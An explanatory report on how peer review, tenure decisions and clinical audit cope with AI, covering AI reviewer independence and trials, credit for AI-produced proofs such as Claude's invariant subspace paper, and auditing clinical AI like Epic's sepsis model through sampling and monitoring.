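With four reviewers and r = 0.5, the effective number of reviewers is 4/2.5, or 1.6. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.5, a hundred reviewers count as slightly less than two.

In the 60-paper experiment, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49. Pairs of human scores correlated at only 0.14 (0.18 across the whole conference), and AI scores correlated with human ones at 0.15. For a mixed panel, r is the average over all six pairs of reviewers. If the correlations between scores stand in for the correlations between errors, panels of four compare like this:

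| Panel | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Four humans | 2.8 |
| Three humans and one AI | 2.8 |
| Two humans and two AIs | 2.5 |
| Four AIs | 1.6 |

By this estimate, a single AI reviewer is about as independent of the human reviewers as they are of each other, but additional AI reviewers add little. The same calculation suggests that one covert AI review reduces independence less than two on the same paper. If 21% of reviews are AI-written, about a fifth of papers would receive two.

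The estimate is rough, because sixty papers are a small sample and reviewers' scores can agree either because they recognise a good paper or because they make the same mistake. If the two models were better judges than people, their scores would correlate strongly, and that would not be a problem. Their weak agreement with human scores counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The formula also ignores how good each reviewer is. Four AIs would still beat four humans if each AI's typical error were about a quarter smaller than a human's. That is conceivable, given how noisy human reviewing is. When NeurIPS had separate committees assess the same papers in 2021, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. Nobody knows whether AI reviewers are accurate enough, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality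 to check them against.

Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are scattered and partly cancel out, while AI errors come from similar training data and recur everywhere. This is their strongest argument because the problem extends beyond a single paper. Authors who are unlucky with three human reviewers can submit to another conference and get new ones, but if that conference relies on the same model, they may well get the same objections again. The researchers also found that AI reviewers give higher scores when authors restyle a paper without improving its science.

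### What AI reviewers do well

AAAI ran the largest official trial. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review. This was added to at least two human reviews, replacing none, and gave no score or recommendation. The system examined each paper in five steps, covering matters such as the evaluation and mathematical correctness, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews were ready within a day and cost less than $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

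Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in spotting technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

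These ratings came from people who chose to answer and who knew which review was the AI's. The committee members' more specific answers are more informative. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI was poor at judging whether a paper was new or important.

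The researchers also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, against 43% for a model that was simply told to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on overstated or misjudged significance (45%), which fits the written complaints. However, one language model invented the errors and another judged whether the reviews mentioned them, so the test may favour mistakes that models readily generate. The test also did not count false alarms. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35% for current tools that look for errors in papers.

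AI can also help without writing the review. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent reviewers comments on their drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews.

None of this has reduced anyone's workload yet, because the AAAI reviews were added to the human ones. To reduce it, AI reviews would have to replace some human reviews, and the table above suggests that if they replaced one in four, independence might fall only slightly. But if the AI is good at finding errors and poor at judging importance, the remaining human reviewers would have to spend their time on importance, which most review forms don't ask them to do.

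### An official AI review beside the human ones

AAAI's arrangement is probably the best of the proposed repairs. The label avoids presenting AI output as a human reviewer's judgment, and leaving out the score stops AI leniency from raising a paper's average. An editor who already has an AI review also learns little from a reviewer who pastes in another. Emi suggests using the official AI review to check that human reviewers aren't just repeating obvious criticisms. An area chair could use this check to see how much each reviewer adds, but not to prove misconduct. When Saha and colleagues compared reviews with AI-written reviews of the same paper, many that had merely been polished with AI scored as high for similarity as fully AI-generated ones.

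A reviewer who reads the AI's list of problems before writing her own may follow it, in which case the two are no longer independent. In the AAAI survey, 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, which could mean that they learned something or that they deferred to it. EMNLP 2026, a conference on natural language processing, avoids the problem by showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews. NeurIPS is testing how AI help affects reviews by randomly assigning volunteer reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group produced them.

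### Making reviewers answer for their reviews

Reviewers need no licence and are usually unpaid, so a conference can penalise them only by taking away the chance to publish. ICLR's policy for 2026 required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for any falsehoods it produced. In November 2025, amid complaints about AI-written reviews, ICLR announced that people who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. In a later retrospective, ICLR said it would drop reviewers whom area chairs had repeatedly flagged for low-quality work, but gave no number for papers rejected because of poor reviews.

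ICML carried out its threat, but the penalty also hit co-authors who may have followed every rule, and it did not affect the 108 offenders who had no submission tied to their reviewing. Journals have even less leverage, since the worst they can usually do is stop sending a reviewer papers, which some reviewers would welcome.

Liability works best against statements that an area chair can check, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Bland praise for a weak paper and long lists of vague objections contain nothing false. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a blog post by a researcher who was a reviewer and an author that year, describes a review with more than twenty criticisms, several of them wrong and many impossible to answer. The researcher suspected AI use but couldn't prove it. Each extra objection took the reviewer almost no effort to add, while many took the authors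 a paragraph to refute.

The post concludes that conferences should remove reviewers who repeatedly behave this way, whatever tools they use. That is close to what ICLR did, and it spares area chairs from proving who wrote a text. But someone still has to read the review closely enough to see that it is bad, and area chairs are already among the most overloaded people in peer review.

### Fewer submissions

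Another approach is to limit submissions. Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead investigator. It set this cap after some researchers submitted unusually large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and it suspected that they had used AI tools. The agency also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, but the cap is far easier to enforce because it only requires counting.

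A cap on applications replaces the limit that effort used to set, but it won't do much to reduce the total. The NIH said that relatively few investigators averaged more than six applications a year. If AI helps everyone else go from two to four, reviewers' work doubles without anyone breaking the rule. A large laboratory can also put forward more of its members as lead investigators. The cap is a good defence against a flood of applications from a few people, which is a real risk. ICLR's organisers were aware of possible cases in which authors had submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper.

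ICML requires each submission to supply a reviewer, so the reviewing required of authors grows with the number of submissions. This can discourage submissions only if reviewing takes real work. An author who can paste in a chatbot's answer does almost none, so the requirement needs the enforcement that led to the 497 rejections.

### Reasons that someone can question

Conferences could also ask reviewers to show how they reached their conclusions. ICML's guidance for the limited-use rule suggests a workflow that would leave such a record. The reviewer writes down the strengths, the weaknesses and her three main reasons without AI, and only then uses AI to polish the text. If she had to submit those notes before getting access to the AI, the area chair could compare them with the final review. NeurIPS could enforce this order in its experiment, which runs through an interface built into the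 reviewing website, although a reviewer could still open another chatbot separately.

Official AI reviews are easier to trace than human ones. AAAI saved the output of every stage, so an investigator can see where an objection appeared or got lost. In the planted-error test, for instance, the step that assessed significance caught some errors that the final review left out. Few human reviewers could reconstruct their own thinking so precisely. The saved text doesn't prove why the model reached its conclusion, but it helps engineers find the stage that needs fixing.

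Area chairs can also make objections answerable by saying early which ones matter. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a 2026 pilot in which area chairs write a first summary review before the authors reply. Authors facing twenty criticisms would then know which to address, and a careless reviewer would gain less from listing many. This works only if the area chair has read the paper and the reviews, and the ICLR figures on AI-assisted summaries make that harder to assume.

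A chatbot can supply written reasons on request, but answers to live questions are harder to fake. At the NIH, the scientists assigned to an application have to explain their scores to the rest of the panel if the application is discussed, and a colleague who has read it can ask about any part. The agency has also barred its reviewers from using generative AI since 2023, mainly to protect confidentiality. Outsiders can't run a detector on the reports because they are not public, so the discussion is probably a better safeguard than the ban. A conference can't hold such a meeting for 19,000 papers, but it could question a random sample of reviewers by video if its area chairs were willing to do more unpaid work.

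## What does tenure certify when AI does part of the research?

When a US university decides whether to employ a researcher for the rest of her career, it reads a file that includes her peer-reviewed papers. Journal reviewers judged those papers one at a time, but the tenure committee uses them to judge her, so it has to assume that she did the thinking in them and that her judgment will stay good for another thirty years.

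### How a university decides

A new assistant professor is on probation, and her colleagues usually review her progress partway through. The University of Rochester's *Appendix III—3rd Year Reappointment, Tenure, and Promotion Guidelines* uses this review to establish whether the university should make a longer commitment and to advise her on how to improve. Georgia Tech (2026) runs its equivalent much like a tenure case, but without letters from outside experts.

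Those letters are central to the tenure decision. The University of Maryland's *Sample Letter to External Evaluator (Tenure and Promotion)* asks for a confidential opinion on the quality of the candidate's research and of the journals and presses that published it. Her department then votes, and committees and administrators above it add their own recommendations. Arizona State University (2024) expects each level to consider the earlier views but reach its own. If she is denied tenure, she normally has to leave within about a year. Tenure would protect her from dismissal, so she could publish conclusions that her employer, its donors or the government dislike.

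The assumption that judgment shown in past work will carry over to future work matters more for tenure than for licensing, because a state can make doctors take courses or sit another test, while a university seldom reopens a tenure decision. The assumption that a signed paper reflects the signer's own judgment was already weak in some fields, since the head of a laboratory may sign papers on experiments that students designed. Committees handle this by asking co-authors who did what. They can't usefully ask a language model, but they might learn more from a saved record of the candidate's sessions with it than from a co-author's memory.

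### Why AI cannot be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). According to Enago's summary, *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, AI tools cannot be authors under these rules because they "cannot assume responsibility for the accuracy, integrity" and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, took the same position in 2023. It added that AI tools, which are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

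The medical editors' longstanding definition requires an author to have contributed substantially, drafted or revised the text, approved the final version and agreed to answer for it. A model can arguably meet the first two requirements, so the ban on listing models as authors rests on the other two. The ban makes sense for a journal, which needs somebody to contact when a reader finds an error. But it means a byline names the people who answer for a paper, so a tenure committee may be wrong to read it as a list of those who had the ideas.

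Some editors also want to reserve certain kinds of thinking for people. In August the medical journal JAMA barred AI from generating opinion pieces and letters to the editor, which must contain "human-originated insight", according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). For ordinary research papers, JAMA requires authors to disclose how they used AI.

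### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed with the name of its AI model, "Claude, Anthropic". The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that maps no such subspace into itself, so the answer is no.

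According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a closing note in the paper says that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic researchers then read and confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. The model had also used a construction from an OpenAI result on a more modest question, which it read on 5 November. OpenAI's construction keeps the operator's building blocks apart, while Claude's links copies of one block through small perturbations. If a human had made that change, tenure letter writers would probably have praised it as the paper's main idea.

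Readers can believe the theorem without trusting the signature, because a computer can check every step of a version written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Matemáticas y sus fronteras warns that no machine checks whether the Lean statement means the same as the paper's, and mentions small differences between the two. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unpacked the formal statement, confirmed that it is the Hilbert-space problem, and ran the proof through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it.

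Anthropic posted the paper on a code-sharing site, where no authorship rule applied. A journal that followed the medical editors' rule would have to refuse Claude as an author and ask the researchers to sign instead. The byline would name people whose part, according to the paper, was to read, confirm and edit. In this case, the rule that protects responsibility would make the signature assumption false.

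### What a committee can credit

Most of the evidence on AI-produced research comes from mathematics, where a computer can confirm a result regardless of who found it. In a declaration published in September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy worked because the two abilities usually went together in people, and licensing examinations work for medical graduates for the same reason. Someone who had proved a hard theorem almost certainly understood the subject around it. With AI, a candidate can now obtain a proof without that understanding.

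András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, is less sympathetic. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he points out that the profession has long given its best publications and prizes to people who solved old problems. Some colleagues are saying that building theories is what matters only now that AI solves those problems, and he thinks AI may soon be good at building theories too. If he is right, the carry-over assumption fails even for a candidate who did everything herself, because she may keep her skill for thirty years but the university can't know how long it will need it.

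Choosing a problem earns little credit when the problem is already famous. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, tested whether Claude could put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Claude did so in 11 days, largely autonomously, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Peng deserves credit for trying it, but the theorem dates from around 1637, so choosing it is weak evidence of his taste in problems. A scholar who asks a good new question shows much more taste. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), by a group of geometers, insists that mathematicians should remain the "sole judges of the interest of a result", but this recommendation is not evidence that they judge better than AI.

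Credit for steering a model and improving its output is harder to settle. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) describes using AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. He and his adviser then spent three weeks reworking the proof until they felt they had found the right idea behind it. That work is probably better evidence of his ability as a mathematician than the original proof is. But journals mostly reward whoever publishes first, and partway through the reworking he began to worry that someone else would publish before him.

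Two proposals for dividing the credit are in direct conflict. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give no credit for work that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to what remains, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or taking responsibility. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that departments value the expertise people gain from their own proofs and partial progress, even when AI has done overlapping work.

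Guo's rule could suit a prize for adding to human knowledge, but it would be unfair for tenure, because a tenure file covers about six years and the tools improve every few months. A proof that took a candidate a year in 2022 would count for nothing in 2026, even though it showed the ability the committee wants to assess. The Harvard approach fits tenure better, but in practice the committee would have difficulty knowing whether the candidate did the work by hand.

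Committees also have to work out whose ideas the model used. OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, lists only "OPENAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that this hides the separate contributions of the staff, the software and earlier mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations, credits the basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Torres (2026) reports in the digest *No. 025* that Buckmaster also says OpenAI proposed that he write up the result as sole author, without his collaborator Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. If his account is accurate, a committee could have learned very little from a single name on that paper.

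### AI in the assessment itself

Committees and letter writers can delegate to AI too, but there is little evidence on how often they do. Universities keep tenure letters confidential, so outsiders can't run a detector over them as Pangram did with conference reviews. The best-known source is *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, a 2025 report by the American Association of University Professors. In December 2024, the association invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take a survey and received about 500 replies. It cautions that the results may not represent its members or academics in general. A quarter of respondents used AI for service, administration or teaching tasks, and some mentioned letters of recommendation. The report doesn't say how many wrote such letters with AI, or whether any of the letters concerned tenure.

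The AAUP recommends that decisions on hiring, tenure, promotion and dismissal not rely "primarily or exclusively" on AI, that decision-makers check its findings for themselves, and that the person concerned receive the data. A stricter bullet point beneath this rules out using information from such tools as the basis for these decisions. A committee that used AI to summarise a candidate's papers and then read the papers would satisfy the first version but might break the second. Universities decide whether to adopt the AAUP's advice.

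Dickinson College's *FPC AI Policy* (2026) describes a moratorium on generative AI in review documents, which the college's personnel committee announced after a faculty survey that drew more than sixty replies. Outside experts may not use language models to summarise or evaluate a colleague's work, because the college wants the specialist's own opinion. Review committees may not use them either, partly because the files contain unfinished manuscripts and students' comments. Candidates must write their own statements, and the committee would "rather have a clunky document" than a polished one that hides the rough spots. The committee has since let candidates use AI to find patterns in their student feedback, if they read every form themselves.

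Dickinson admits that it won't always detect AI use, so its moratorium depends mainly on honesty. The moratorium covers only the assessment, and faculty may still use AI in the research under review if they are open about it, follow the standards of their field and answer for any errors. So an outside expert who obeys the rule may spend days writing a letter about ideas that came from a model.

### Proposals for changing tenure

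Many of the proposals begin with disclosure. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) proposes that journals and conferences require detailed statements of how authors used AI, and opens with one. Harvard CMSA suggests borrowing from the laboratory sciences, where papers may list who did the analysis, checking and writing. This would help with the signature assumption, because a committee could read who did what instead of guessing from the byline. But it depends on candidates telling the truth when their jobs are at stake, and hundreds of ICML reviewers used AI after accepting a rule against it. The statements also have no agreed form, and *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) reported in October that mathematicians had reached no consensus on credit or disclosure.

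An oral defence is harder to fake. British doctoral students already defend their theses before examiners, and a tenure committee could likewise ask outside experts to question a candidate about her papers. Harvard CMSA wants authors to be able to summarise their work clearly and answer questions about it. A candidate who had studied an AI's proof thoroughly could pass, so the defence would show that she understands the work now, but not who had the idea. Her understanding is probably better evidence of her future judgment than the byline. A defence could not cover all of a very large result. According to Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge's claimed proof, which he found with Claude in November, takes up more than 250,000 pages, too many for anyone to answer questions on all of them.

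Committees could also read fewer papers more closely. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts recommends judging applicants on a research statement and three papers they choose themselves. She reports that German and Dutch research funders already limit how many papers they consider, and that every hiring committee she has sat on used three, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. The change would remove the reward for publishing many papers. This matters because Harlev found that the number of new papers posted each month had almost doubled since 2025 in the mathematical fields that AI has affected most. Huiberts thinks applicants would not use one of their three places on a quick AI project, since it would not demonstrate their abilities, but this is true only of weak projects. Claude's five-page proof would be an excellent choice for anyone entitled to sign it, and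 close reading would only confirm its quality.

Harvard CMSA would also give credit for checking results and for turning a verified AI proof into mathematics that people can read. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of this kind within days of Claude's paper, covering its construction. Such work shows understanding, so it is reasonable evidence for the carry-over assumption. But the question of the signature comes up again, because AI can also write explanations, and Claude's work on Fermat shows that it can do formal checking on a huge scale. Credit for routine checking may count for little by the time today's doctoral students come up for tenure.

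The same report suggests that, during the transition, departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans. This would help young mathematicians, who can't know which problems will still be open next year. But the people trying to predict a candidate's career would lose one of the few documents in which she tells them what she intends to do.

### Academic freedom and delegated judgment

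Tenure protects a scholar's judgment by protecting her job. A model has no job to lose, but the protection still matters to the professor who publishes its findings. If an AI analysis shows that a major donor's product is harmful, she takes the same risk by publishing it as if she had done the calculations herself. She also needs the freedom to choose the question and to reject the model's answer.

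Tenure protects much less against influence over the model. The company that makes it decides what it will discuss and how, and the university often decides which product its staff can use. In the AAUP survey, 71% of respondents said that administrators overwhelmingly lead decisions about AI. The report states that 40% thought AI had made academic freedom at least somewhat worse, but elsewhere gives 20% for worse outcomes, perhaps with a stricter cut-off. These are opinions from a small sample, but the concern is reasonable, because an administration that cannot dismiss a professor for her conclusions may still choose the software that helps her reach them. The AAUP asks that faculty have a say in these purchases and be able to opt out.

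A scholar who opts out of using AI keeps her independence, but colleagues who use it may publish first, and her tenure committee may compare her with them. Scholars who use AI depend on companies for access. Professors can recheck the invariant subspace proof because Anthropic published it, but they can't query the internal model that found it. In a field without formal proofs, they would have much less to check.

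## Can clinical audit catch the errors of an AI system?

Clinical audit can catch many of an AI system's errors, particularly those that break a written rule. Rare errors are much harder to find, and so are errors that nobody thought to look for. Audit should still be easier to apply to AI than the other institutions are, because auditors can begin by counting what happened to patients, while a tenure committee needs to know whose judgment it is assessing.

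### The audit cycle and its relatives

In an audit of lisinopril prescribing, clinicians might agree that everyone who takes the drug should have a kidney test at least once a year. They would count how many patients had the test, compare the result with other clinics, add a reminder to patients' records, and count again some months later. The UK also runs national audits of conditions such as stroke, cancer and diabetes, as *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* describes.

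Hospitals have two practices related to clinical audit. At a morbidity and mortality conference, a department discusses a death or complication, and the doctors involved explain what they saw and why they acted as they did. Hospitals also continually review each doctor's performance, using figures such as complication rates. The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits many US hospitals, requires this review.

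These comparisons work because doctors differ. If one surgeon's patients get infections three times as often as her colleagues' patients, her figures stand out even if nobody suspected a problem with her technique. Audit also relies on the correction assumption. *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* explains that seeing a gap between her practice and the target may prompt a clinician to close it, if she is motivated and able to.

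### How much feedback changes clinicians

Clinical audit with feedback modestly improves clinicians' practice. Cochrane's 2025 evidence review, *Audit and feedback*, covers 292 randomised trials. In the 177 that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and a quarter showed a gain of more than 8.6 points. The average gain was 6.2 points in an analysis that gave larger trials more weight. By these two estimates, if 60 of every 100 patients had received the recommended care before, about 63 to 66 would receive it afterwards.

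Feedback had more effect when it concerned the individual's own practice rather than the team's, compared that person with top performers, and came from a respected colleague who knew them. It is hard to see how any of this would apply to software. A doctor who receives feedback can check the AI's work more carefully, but the feedback, like a reprimand, does not change the model.

### When every doctor uses the same system

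Suppose ten doctors renew lisinopril prescriptions themselves. Nine overlook about 2% of worrying kidney tests and the tenth overlooks 15%, so the tenth stands out. If all ten instead rely on one AI system that misreads results from a particular laboratory and overlooks 6% of worrying tests, each doctor's figure will be close to 6% and no doctor will stand out.

An auditor who compares the clinic with a written standard can still find the problem by counting renewals that followed an abnormal test, but only if she decides to count them. Outliers point to problems for which nobody had written a standard, but when clinics share a system, its errors no longer make any one clinic an outlier. Peer review has the same problem when reviewers rely on one model. Comparing clinics that use different systems would restore some of the variation.

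### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case involves a much simpler AI than today's language models. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

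The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (1,709). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had been slow to treat.

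In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic's developers used billing records and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model partly predicted what clinicians had already noticed. Singh thought the definition was wrong for patients, not that Epic had miscalculated. A hospital that audited the model against the same billing records might well have been satisfied with it. An auditor therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the decisions she is checking.

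Results also differed between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists nine hospitals where the same model's AUC ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72. Comparing doctors within the hospital at 0.54 would not have revealed the problem, because they all received the same poor alerts, but the hospital could have found it by comparing itself with the other eight.

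Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It outperformed the old model at every site, but staff would still have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before the blood count that the model needs. An audit that covers only the patients with usable scores makes such a model look more helpful than it is.

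Independent researchers exposed the old model's faults and Epic built a better one, but the new model helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### Updates that change every decision

A doctor's habits usually change slowly, so an audit from last spring is still a partial guide to her work this autumn. An AI system's results can change overnight, and the cause may lie outside the AI. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of software that reads breast X-rays. After an upgrade to the image-processing software, the AI began to recall about four times as many women for further tests, although the change in the images was barely visible to the human eye. Staff reset the AI's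 threshold, and recalls returned to normal.

Mackenzie and colleagues collected data on 498 mammography machines in the UK and found seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. A national programme that buys one AI system would therefore feed it many slightly different kinds of image. Google's system, for example, had found more cancers than the first human reader in tests on old mammograms. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 National Health Service sites ran it on current patients, without letting it affect their care, the new images differed enough that its threshold needed resetting.

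Language models pose a further problem because hospitals often rent them from a provider that can change the model without changing its name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that grade essays and found that their strictness shifted in all five version updates tested, in no consistent direction. A system that judges whether symptoms are urgent could plausibly shift in the same way, though the task is different. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit result from before such a change no longer describes the model in use, and that nothing in the result shows it is out of date.

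### How many cases a sample needs

A common proposal is to have professionals check a random sample of the decisions that software makes alone. In the third phase of Utah's prescription pilot, for example, physicians would read 5–10% of renewals each month. The size of such a sample limits how much it can reveal.

If a system harms patients in a fraction p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, auditors need that chance to be 5% or less, which requires about 3/p cases. Three hundred cases without harm therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

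A cautious regulator would want more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out the numbers for a regulator who initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The table compares the two rules. Its last column assumes physicians read 100 cases a month, or 5% of 2,000 renewals.

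| Harm rate to rule out | Cases needed, rule of three | Cases needed, cautious regulator | Time for the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 915 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,204 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 92,097 | 25 years |

If one renewal in 1,000 harmed a patient, this system would harm two people a month. The sample would include one of them about every ten months, and the system would harm about 20 people in that time. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, physicians would read only about 300 cases from each version, too few to rule out a harm rate just below 1%.

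Auditing a human doctor would take just as large a sample, and no hospital reviews 30,000 of one doctor's cases. But a single doctor treats far fewer patients than an AI system does, and her colleagues are unlikely to share her mistake.

Hospitals that run the same version of a system could get more from the same effort by pooling their samples, so 100 hospitals with 300 cases each would have 30,000. Pooling suits software because it is the same everywhere, whereas pooling 100 doctors' cases would reveal little about any one doctor. But the pooled figure is an average, and the sepsis model shows that an average can hide a hospital where the software hardly works.

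Auditors could also sample the patients most at risk. Suppose the renewal system fails only the 5% of patients with weak kidneys, and harms one in 50 of them. That is one in 1,000 patients overall, so a random sample would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including a harmed patient. A sample of patients with weak kidneys would need only about 150. This works only if the auditors already suspect that kidneys are the problem, so some of the sample should stay random.

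Some standards need no sample because a computer can check every record, for example for a recent blood test. Sampling is for questions that need an expert's judgment, such as whether a chest X-ray is really normal.

Radiologists currently learn about mistakes from discrepancy audits, which compare one reading of an image with another. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that these audits would no longer be available if AI reported normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules do not currently allow. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. This would provide a second reading to compare with the AI's and give trainees practice at recognising normal images.

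### Local validation, monitoring and stopping rules

Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients before relying on it. The variation between sites strongly supports this. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's newer model, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or swamp its nurses with alerts. The four health systems in the study are large and have research staff, but a small rural hospital may have nobody who can do the testing.

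A local test also goes out of date, so hospitals need to keep measuring how well their AI performs. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. Even a radiology group that started building its own algorithms in 2019 didn't monitor them in earnest until 2024, according to *State of the AI*.

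*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal tests that need few cases labelled by experts, with separate tests for a change in the incoming data and for a fall in performance. In mammography, a test on the images might reveal the upgrade before anyone knew whether the AI was missing cancers. Repeated testing without a proper design produces false alarms. A hospital that ran an ordinary test every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would have about an even chance of at least one within 14 weeks even if nothing had changed.

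Another check is to run a fixed set of old cases through the system every day and look for changed answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes doing this with essays, which showed within hours that a provider had restricted access to one of the older models. An unannounced change of model would be harder to spot than a loss of access, but a fixed set is well suited to that too, because the cases stay the same and only the software can have changed.

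Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that hospitals decide in advance what would make them pause a system, such as one serious error that the system caused or an error rate above a set limit. It acknowledges that the evidence it examined did not evaluate whether such measures reduce harm. Setting the rule early is sensible, because it gets harder to switch a system off once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently for comparison, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A stopping rule therefore needs a fallback, which for a system that renews thousands of prescriptions means clinicians with time to take over the renewals.

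### Incident reports and the Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance for hospitals. It recommends that hospitals find out how a vendor tested its product, test it locally, and then monitor it, with more frequent checks for tools that drive clinical decisions than for administrative ones. It also recommends that vendors tell the people who monitor a tool about updates, so that they can run an extra check. Checks prompted by updates address the problem of outdated audits better than a fixed annual cycle. But the guidance is deliberately general and sets no sample size, error limit or timetable.

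It also proposes that hospitals voluntarily report AI-related harm and near misses to an independent organisation, which would share the lessons without identifying the hospital. This could make up for some of the missing outliers. If 40 hospitals each reported what seemed to be a single mishap, the organisation could see the pattern, provided that each report included the product and its version.

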